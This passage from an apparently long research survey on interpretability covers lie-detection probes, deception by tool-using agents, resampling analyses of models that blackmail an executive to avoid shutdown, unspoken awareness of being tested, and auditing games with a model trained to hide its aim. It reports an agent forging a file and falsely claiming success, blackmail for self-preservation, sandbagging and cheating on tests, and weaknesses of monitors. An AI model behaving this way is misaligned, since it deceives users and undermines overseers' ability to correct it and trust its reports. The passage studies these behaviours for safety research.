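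Two other kinds of lie defeated these probes, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying. The team asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, that counted as a lie. (A model might also switch because it treats an expert's opinion as evidence, which would not be a lie in the ordinary sense.)

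For the other kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then went against what the user expected, so the team labelled it as the lie. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, well below chance. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, so the probe had learned something about factual truth, but with the labels swapped.

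One probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model does have a general truth direction, and that training on one domain fails to isolate it. They could also explain which probes transferred by comparing their directions:

similarity(A, B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions, and Σ describes how the activations vary on the test data, so directions in which they barely vary have little effect on the similarity. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But calculating it requires a probe trained on the new domain to supply w_B, so it can't be used to predict how well a probe will detect a kind of lie that nobody has labelled yet.

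The general direction may also play no part in making the model truthful. Steering the model along domain-specific directions made it more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but steering along the general direction made it slightly worse in this respect. The best lie detector in the study is therefore weak evidence for a mechanistic claim about honesty.

Probes can fail in new settings because they rely on cues that merely accompanied the lies in their training data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists several such cues from earlier work, including negation, how probable the text is, its style, and scenarios that involve deception. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to remove such cues. They had a model answer questions as honest characters, such as a fact checker, and as deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor.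 They found the three main directions in which the characters' activations differed, then trained probes using only the activations' coordinates along those directions. This improved transfer between most pairs of datasets, although some scores fell when the training and test data came from the same dataset. The main results come from a model with only 3 billion parameters.

### Short statements that take some working out

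Probes can fail even on single true-or-false sentences, so open-ended text does not explain all of the failures. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained the information, but in a direction that the first probe had not learned.

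Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes could separate correct from incorrect sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three, and true and false statements were mixed together in plots of the activations for the harder sums. The model may not have computed these answers by the last token, but the study did not compare the probes with the model's own answers. Harder statements were also longer, which could account for some of the decline.

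An agent's report often depends on several earlier steps, as these sums do. Both this dependence and the report's length are reasons to expect a truth probe to perform poorly on it.

### Turning many scores into one verdict

A probe can score every token of an answer, so a researcher needs a rule for combining the scores s₁ … s_T. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several such rules, including these:

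| Rule | Score for the whole answer |
|---|---|
| Last token | s_T |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_T) / T |
| Maximum | the highest single score |
| Maximum of rolling means | the highest average over any k tokens in a row |
| Attention | a weighted average, with weights learned in training |

Suppose a 500-token answer contains a 10-token lie near the beginning, and a perfect probe gives those tokens a score of 1 and the rest 0. The last-token rule gives 0 and misses the lie. The mean is 10/500 = 0.02, which is easily mistaken for noise. The maximum is 1, and so is the maximum rolling mean over k = 10 tokens.

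The maximum is much more vulnerable to false alarms. Suppose the probe wrongly flags 1% of honest tokens, and that these errors are independent. The chance that an honest 500-token answer has at least one flagged token is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

so the rule flags about 99% of honest answers. To flag only 1% of them, the probe could wrongly flag no more than about one token in 50,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real figure would usually be lower than 99%, but the problem still grows with length. Even a threshold set to flag 1% of honest 500-token answers would flag nearly 10% of answers ten times as long. Rolling means help because one stray token with a score of 1 raises the average over ten tokens to only 0.1.

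No rule for combining token scores has worked best in every setting. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that attention pooling raised too many alarms on long texts, and proposed replacing its weighted average with the highest-scoring token. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), however, taking the maximum was worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons, and lowered AUROC by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. That study trained its directions on last tokens and applied them to every token, so a probe trained to score all tokens might have done better with the maximum.

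### Deception by agents that use tools

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications. Each of the 477 tasks put the agent under some pressure, such as a faulty file or an order from someone in authority. In one task, a user wanted to return a cabinet and asked the agent to forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this, but another wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

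The output measure here is a judgment about a whole trajectory. An LLM grader checked each report against the record of what the agent had seen and done, looking for falsification (a false claim), concealment (leaving out a known problem) and equivocation (evasive wording). Among the runs it could decide, the grader found deception in 24.8% of those by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of the 472 by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

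The team then trained probes on these labels, adding artificial dialogues because real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce. They scored each run by its highest-scoring token. The table shows the results on 332 real runs by Gemini models, with thresholds set to allow false alarms on 1%, 2% or 5% of neutral turns.

| Target | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
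| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 7 of the 37 runs with falsification at the strictest threshold. AUROC compares each deceptive run with each honest one, so it can be high when most deceptive runs score above most honest ones. To be caught with few false alarms, deceptive runs must score above even the highest-scoring honest turns, and few did. The false-alarm rate is also measured per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so more than 1% of honest runs could raise an alarm.

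The second row adds only two deceptive runs to the 37, so these results provide little evidence about concealment or equivocation. The team also replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of the agents' own. The results therefore show how a second model represents a misleading transcript, but can't show what happened inside the agent that wrote it.

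*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results from probes on the agents themselves. It trained probes on up to 152,980 examples and tested them on agents carrying out sabotage. With false alarms held to 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the large language model Kimi K3 did. The difference was 25 to 28 percentage points for the agent Qwen3.5-397B. The probes and monitors were closer when measured by AUROC. The two studies differ in their models, training data and tasks, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. But *Telling FIBS* is good evidence that a probe can be useful on an agent even though truth probes often transfer badly.

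### Will the agent call a tool?

Researchers can also get back to a short list of answers by asking a yes-or-no question about an agent, such as whether its next step will be a tool call. In some models a single token shows the answer, because every tool call opens with the same special marker. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) used this in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* to apply activation patching to prompts several hundred tokens long.

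They found that changing one verb could change whether Qwen3-8B called a tool. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. The team kept 500 pairs of prompts in which changing the verb had this effect. Patching a single layer 24 activation from the end of a "write" prompt into the end of a "discuss" prompt produced a tool call every time. Averaging the difference between the two activations over 300 pairs gave a steering vector for tool calls. On the other 200 pairs, adding this vector raised the rate of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate from 100% to 0%.

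The vector also worked in longer interactions, though less reliably. The team tried it on customer-service conversations with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 available tools. Adding the vector produced a tool call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have written text. Subtracting it prevented 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. Random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions, so this is strong causal evidence that the vector affects whether the model calls a tool.

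Gong and colleagues partly explained where the signal came from. The instructions on how to format a tool call made the model likely to call a tool by default, with a probability of 0.85 for a neutral request. Verbs such as "discuss" lowered this to 0.004 by activating features that suppressed the call. Disabling the five strongest of these features restored tool calls on only 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts, so much of the suppression must come from elsewhere.

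Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, studied why models call tools too often. Qwen3.5-9B made a call in 96% of the cases that needed one, but held back in only 38% of the cases that didn't. The team used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with each choice and measured the margin m, the average activation of the "call" features minus that of the "no call" features. They then fitted

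P(call) = σ( βm + β₀ )

If the decision depended only on the balance between the two groups, β₀ would be zero and the model would call a tool half the time when m = 0. In Qwen3.5-4B, the estimated probability of a call at m = 0 was 89%. Steering to cancel this bias improved accuracy on the no-call cases by 4 to 17 percentage points in five of six models, but usually lowered it by up to 5 points on the cases that needed a call. Overall accuracy fell in the smallest model.

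The choice was two-way partly because of how the researchers built their features. An LLM grader had sorted the responses into four types, but the team used only tool calls and requests for more information, leaving out direct answers and refusals. The experiments also covered only single turns.

A probe can instead predict whether a tool is needed, rather than whether the model will call one. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) read activations before each step of recorded agent runs and predicted tool need with 75.3% accuracy in one model and 71.4% in another. In replays with the first model, the probe flagged about three quarters of the cases where the model failed to make a necessary call. Removing the most important features changed the probe's prediction, but the researchers did not test whether this also changed the model's action.

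### What the tool-call decision leaves out

Gong and colleagues did not evaluate whether the model chose the right tool, gave it valid arguments or finished the task. Shi and colleagues checked some of this and found that, in five of their six models, the calls still made under steering had almost the same accuracy in their function names and arguments. This shows that steering did little damage to those calls, but it doesn't explain how the model chose the function or wrote the arguments.

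These omissions matter for detecting deception. The agent that forged the cabinet's return label sent it with a tool call, and an agent forwarding the real label would have made the same kind of call. A complete explanation of why the model called a tool at that step would not distinguish the two cases, because they differ in which file the agent attached and what it later told the user.

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, trained a probe on Qwen3-32B to predict whether the output of one tool call would supply an argument to a later one, as when an agent looks up a customer's number and then uses it to find an order. The probe's AUROC was 0.869, compared with 0.792 for a prediction based only on the order of the calls. Patching the activations at the earlier call slightly shifted the probe's output at a later step,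 but the agent's next tool call never changed. The model's activations contain information about how its calls fit together, but this experiment gives no evidence that the information affects what the agent does next.

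## Blackmail by reasoning models: resampling whole chains of thought

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it acts. The chain of thought often includes a reason for the action, but that reason may not be what caused it. Researchers have examined this in a test where models blackmail an executive who plans to shut them down.

The test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. The model plays Alex, an agent that handles email at a fictional company. The emails show that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and install a replacement, and that he is having an affair. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, DeepSeek-R1 in 79% and Qwen3-235B in 9%. These models are old, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the same tests.

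The chains of thought contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which suggest that the models blackmail to preserve themselves. Anthropic's control experiments fit this explanation. When the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict between its goals and the company's, no model blackmailed anyone. When they contained only the threat, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed someone in 86% of runs. Anthropic's researchers did not settle on a motive, but they suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning that the shutdown would hurt the company, and suspicion about the setup.

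They had also written the emails to rule out other options. For example, the chief executive is on a long flight and out of contact, and colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind. This pushed misbehaviour into a single category that was easy to count, but it also made the situation less realistic.

### Resampling from each sentence

Macar and colleagues ran a version of this scenario on four open reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each model they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. For each sentence in these chains, they kept the text before it and had the model continue from there 100 times. Each continuation is called a rollout, and drawing many from the same point is called resampling. An LLM grader sorted the responses into six categories: explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing,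 deception, professional appeal and acceptance.

The method comes from earlier work on mathematics by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*. They defined the counterfactual importance of a sentence Sᵢ as

importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p[A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ] ‖ p[A] )

A is the outcome when Sᵢ stays in the text, A′ is the outcome when the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ in its place, and KL is the divergence between the two distributions of outcomes. The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ keeps only rollouts in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one. Without this condition, many rollouts would repeat the old sentence and couldn't be used to test whether it mattered. The researchers compare meanings by using a separate language model to turn each sentence into a vector, then measuring the angle between the vectors.

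An older approach was to interrupt the model after each sentence and force it to answer at once. *Thought Anchors* shows that this can miss a sentence's effect on the final answer. In one example, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each give 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, with no zero in front. In the rollouts, accuracy fell steadily between sentences 6 and 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model switched to converting the number to decimal first. Forced answers missed the jump because the model had not yet done the conversion.

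Across ten hard problems, sentences that made a plan or reversed an earlier step had higher counterfactual importance than calculations did. Measuring importance with forced answers had instead ranked calculations higher. A calculation can be necessary for the answer and still score low under resampling if the plan before it makes the calculation almost certain to follow.

### Ideas that come back

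A model may drop an idea at one point and write it a few sentences later. Resampling once would then make the idea look unimportant, even if the model depends on it. Macar and colleagues therefore measured resilience, the number of times they had to intervene before an idea stayed away:

1. Delete the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one.
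3. If the two are similar enough, go to the new sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears, and count the rounds that the idea survived.

They then recalculated importance using only rollouts in which the idea never returned:

importance++(Sᵢ) = KL( p[A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i] ‖ p[A] )

The ordinary measure was roughly the same for every kind of sentence, so it did not show what drove the blackmail. On the stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email to Kyle about exposing the affair, had higher importance. Sentences about self-preservation had a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. They were also the least resilient in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

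If two outcomes each have a probability of 50%, shifting the probability by a small amount δ gives a divergence of about 2δ². A divergence of 0.002 then means a shift of about 3 percentage points (δ ≈ 0.032). If the starting probability were 95%, the same divergence would mean a shift of only about 1.4 points. With 100 rollouts, the standard error on a 50% rate is 5 points, so one sentence's rollouts are too few to detect such a small effect, and the finding depends on averages over many sentences.

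The team also found that inserting self-preservation sentences into chains of thought barely changed the blackmail rate. They concluded that such sentences are more like rationalisations than causes of the blackmail.

### How much this says about motive

This is good evidence that the sentences declaring a wish to survive have little effect on blackmail, but weaker evidence that the threat of shutdown has little effect, because every rollout began from a prompt that still contained the emails about the wipe. The prompt also told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. A model could write "My primary goal is survival" in response to that instruction, and deleting the sentence would leave both the instruction and the threat in place. So the result is compatible with Anthropic's finding that models stopped blackmailing when the emails contained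 neither a threat nor a conflict.

The categories also overlap in meaning. One example of a planning sentence proposes threatening to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. That sentence counts as planning, although the plan includes the aim of surviving. Some of the importance of plans may also come from how importance++ works. A rollout in which the model never again considers threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, regardless of why the idea didn't recur.

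Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't treat it as settling whether self-preservation occurs in current models. They note that a model's internal representations may differ from what it writes. Still, they argue that a complex decision like this one probably needs written reasoning, so the text is more informative than it would be for an easy question.

Motives are hard to establish even when researchers vary the prompt instead of the reasoning. *Why did my model do that* examined why the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a test. It attributed this to ambiguous instructions, not to a wish to be deployed or to survive. A reply disputed the conclusion for o3, citing more detailed experiments that also tested whether the consequences of the result affected the model's behavior.

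### Sentences the model would not have written

Many earlier studies tested chains of thought by inserting sentences that a person had written. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would be unlikely to produce that sentence at that point. An on-policy edit uses a sentence that the model produced from the same preceding text. To make on-policy edits, they sampled several possible next sentences from the model and kept those that expressed the meaning they wanted, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

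The researchers compared off-policy and on-policy edits in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. The off-policy edits included handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model had written in another run. All three had almost no effect on how often the model misbehaved. On-policy edits had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated the misbehaviour.

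The differences in what the model wrote immediately afterwards were much smaller. The table shows how often it ignored the inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan. (In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but carried on as before.)

| Task | Handwritten: ignored | Sampled: ignored | Handwritten: plan changed | Sampled: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
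| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan almost as often as sampled ones, but the new plan wasn't always better. After the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model moved from thinking about Kyle's passcode to thinking about how to use his affair. In another run, the model was considering whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode when the sampled sentence "However, that's speculative" led it to consider writing to the board about the business risks of the shutdown.

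Sampled sentences may work better partly because they fit the preceding text more closely. The team also had an agent with access to the model's token probabilities write sentences, but these were still less effective than sampled ones, so being probable is not enough. In mathematics, however, the model ignored sampled sentences more often than handwritten ones, perhaps because a correction to a calculation makes sense in almost any context.

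A study that uses only handwritten edits could therefore wrongly conclude that a chain of thought has little influence on a decision, because the model may have ignored the edited sentences only because they didn't fit.

### Influences that the text never mentions

A chain of thought can also leave out something that affected the answer. Macar and colleagues studied this using multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. They ran a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

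They then moved the first sentence of that chain into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish the chain 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. This works like activation patching, with text in place of activations.

The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model without the hint accepted the borrowed reasoning and continued from it, so the reasoning was not obviously wrong. The team calls this "nudged reasoning" because the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all runs, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. A monitor that searches for one false sentence could easily miss this influence.

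The questions were selected, since hints usually don't change a model's answer. But the team found a similar pattern in a more realistic task, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. Only the name on each résumé varied, to suggest different ethnicities and genders, and the model almost never mentioned these as a reason. On average, the kinds of sentence in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and a white man. This mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

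Here the outcome was a yes or a no, so the researchers could replace KL divergence with a simple difference:

effect = P(yes | text up to and including the sentence) − P(yes | text before it)

Unlike KL divergence, this shows the direction of the effect. It also separates sentences that cause a decision from those that reflect one the model has already made. Chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the acceptance rate by up to 7.5 percentage points.

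### What resampling gives up

Resampling replaces the single forward pass of ordinary patching with a distribution over complete responses, so it measures what happens when the model continues writing, including when it corrects itself or returns to an idea. It also doesn't require access to the model's weights. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* used resampling through a commercial interface to study how the actions of GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro in simple games affected what they did next.

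The drawback is that the resulting claims are about text. Removing a sentence about survival can show that the sentence matters little, but it can't identify the attention heads or features that led the model to blackmail. In slides on their work, Macar and colleagues compare a reasoning model's chain of thought to the activations in a forward pass. The analogy is useful, but the model produces each sentence through many forward passes, which resampling doesn't explain.

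Somebody also still has to choose the list of possible outcomes. Suppose removing a sentence lowers explicit blackmail from 60% to 40% of responses and raises veiled threats from 20% to 40%. With six categories that separate the two, the divergence is about 0.115. If the grader counted both as blackmail, the divergence would be zero. The results also depend on how well the grader applies the categories.

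Another limit is the compute that resampling requires. The responses in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so 100 rollouts per sentence means about 14,400 continuations for a single response. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that resampling is less local than its own approach, because resampling replaces the sentences the model wrote with new ones. The paper's approach removes parts of the reasoning and measures how this affects the original sentences.

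### Patching inside a chain of thought

Several researchers have tried to connect the text to the model's internals. Bogdan and colleagues found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, often planning sentences. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads. The team also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. The results agreed only modestly with those from resampling (the average rank correlation was 0.20). Some disagreement is natural because blocking attention aims to isolate a sentence's direct effects, while resampling also includes its effects through all the text that follows.

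Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, patched the activations of individual reasoning steps. They gave Qwen3-4B a list of facts about made-up names and asked questions that required following two to six links from one name to the next. The model wrote the name it reached at each step. They also ran a version of the prompt in which one changed fact led to a different name at one step, then copied the activations from where the model wrote that name into the matching place in the original run. If the model used its written step, its final answer should change to a specific name they knew in advance.

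This happened in 76.9% of cases when they patched layer 8 of 36, compared with about 11% when they patched a random position. Editing the written name instead changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. They concluded that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its stated steps. But patching the original fact in the prompt, which they treated as the upper limit for patching, changed the answer in only 83% of cases. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the limits of patching rather than a flaw in text edits.

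Macar and colleagues had found the opposite problem, that handwritten edits can understate the text's influence. The tasks could explain the difference, since a model following a chain of names has to use the last name it wrote, while a model reasoning about blackmail doesn't have to act on a doubt it wrote in passing. The lookup task also had one correct final answer and one predicted alternative, and the blackmail scenario has neither. Even on lookups, the results varied with the model. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of steps that mattered fell from 68% on two-link questions to 30% on six-link questions, while for Qwen3-4B it stayed between 75% and 79%.

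*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* tested a model of only 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems. Copying one attention head's output from a run with written reasoning into a run without it had little effect. Copying the outputs of many heads together moved the model's prediction substantially towards the one it made after reasoning. When the researchers disabled a set of heads found this way, accuracy with written reasoning fell from 65.6% to zero, whereas disabling random heads reduced it to 37.5%. The test had only 32 problems, and the patching experiments measured only the first token of the answer. Disabling the heads also damaged basic arithmetic, so they were not specific to step-by-step reasoning.

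*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) instead removed the direction for the answer token from the model's activations and checked whether the final answer switched between right and wrong. In the strongest case it switched 55% of the time, but the averages for the two 32-billion-parameter models were 16.7% and 11.7%. These figures use whichever intervention strength changed the answer's probability most.

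All of these experiments had answers that were easy to check. For the blackmail scenario, the best evidence about internal causes comes from steering. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then used its activations on these stories to build a steering vector for each emotion.

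Anthropic's post of the same title (2026) reports blackmail tests in which the team steered an early, unreleased version of the model with these vectors. Without steering, the model blackmailed in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The released model rarely blackmails. These experiments support a claim about internal representations, which resampling can't do, but they don't show that the model has feelings. They also used a different model from the four that Macar and colleagues studied.

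The "anger" vector shows why the choice of outcome still matters. Adding a moderate amount of it increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. A measure that counted only blackmail would score that disclosure as an improvement.

In separate coding tests that had no honest solution, adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its reasoning stayed calm and methodical. In those cases, the reasoning contained no desperate sentence for a researcher to remove and resample. Because the team added the vector, the tests don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

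## Describing activations in words: natural language autoencoders and auditing tests

A probe can only detect a property that someone has already chosen to label. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Researchers did not yet know what property to probe for, so they used a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. At many points before the reply, the descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker. This led the team to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language.

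Anthropic published the tool, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May 2026. It needs no labels, but its own output is open-ended, so researchers have to work out how to check it.

### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser V, receives a single activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z of a few hundred tokens. The second, the reconstructor R, reads only z and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average squared error

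L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², with z sampled from V(h)

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that allow a better reconstruction earn a higher reward.

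This objective doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The team therefore starts by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This initial training gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which further training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The descriptions keep the style of Claude's summaries and possibly their biases.

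### The rabbit again

The team applied an NLA to Opus 4.6 on the couplet about the man who grabbed a carrot. At the newline after the first line, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, including guesses that the verse would end by revealing one. It also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but that line was not in the prompt.

To check whether the rabbit mattered, the team edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

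Δ = R(z edited) − R(z original)

They then added Δ at the newline as a steering vector. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is causal evidence that the description captured something the model uses to rhyme. But a vector made from the word "mouse" might just promote that word. The team's second experiment avoids this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited vectors,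 which made odd answers much more likely. But the behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such edits connect the activation to the model's choice. They argue that the edits can't show whether the activation holds a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, because steering would affect all of these in the same way.

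### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers usually look for this recognition in what the model writes, so they miss any suspicion it doesn't write down. In one run of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

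To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had an LLM grader read the descriptions for those tokens. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader flagged at least one description. The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

| Source of transcripts | Share counted as aware |
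|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real users of Claude.ai | under 1% |

In the destructive-actions test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The share exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any awareness of being tested.

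Counting a transcript because of one description in 50 has the same weakness as scoring an answer by its highest-scoring token. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9% of transcripts. The low figure for real users suggests that the error rate is below one in 1,000 for ordinary conversations, but errors could be more common on text that looks like a benchmark.

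The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it found awareness in fewer transcripts than reading the model's own writing did. The descriptions did not mention an openly stated suspicion even at tokens next to it.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the team checked whether the measure moved as expected when they changed the conditions. They compared tests with real use, and they also steered the model with a vector built from prompts that said it was being tested. Adding the vector raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed level on every one, though several differences were within noise. The team concludes that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of being tested, but warns against reading 26% as the model's own estimate of the chance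 that it is being tested.

Šekrst and Geld object that an activation would also pass these checks if it recorded only that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. Some of the excerpts counted as aware support this objection. One reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which identifies a format without expressing any suspicion. The steering check is harder to explain by format alone, because the prompts used to derive the vector explicitly mention testing. But it shows only that an NLA can report the idea of a test after researchers have added it, not that the idea was there before.

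### Finding a hidden aim

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden aim, and investigators who don't know the aim try to find it. The chosen aim provides the ground truth that is otherwise missing.

Anthropic's 2025 game used a model trained to please reward models. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. Investigators could easily notice the odd recipes, but they also had to discover what connected them to the model's other odd behaviours. Successful investigations depended heavily on access to the training data.

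Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned the game into an automated benchmark. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigates a target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden aim. An LLM grader awards a win if the agent's report establishes that the target knows its habits exploit documented biases of reward models.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of its activations across the answer, and found references to "known reward model biases". The NLA had not been trained on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the target model, which had been trained on them.

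The tool raised the win rate at least fourfold, but the agent still failed more than 85% of the time. The team had also trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model biases, guidance that an investigator of an unfamiliar model would lack. Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The team had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, a change they considered fairer but that could favour NLAs.

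The NLA mainly helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. It also gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, because they quickly found the invented documents there.

In simpler auditing games, a model is trained to keep a single word secret. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained this way. NLA descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models.

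### What a good reconstruction leaves open

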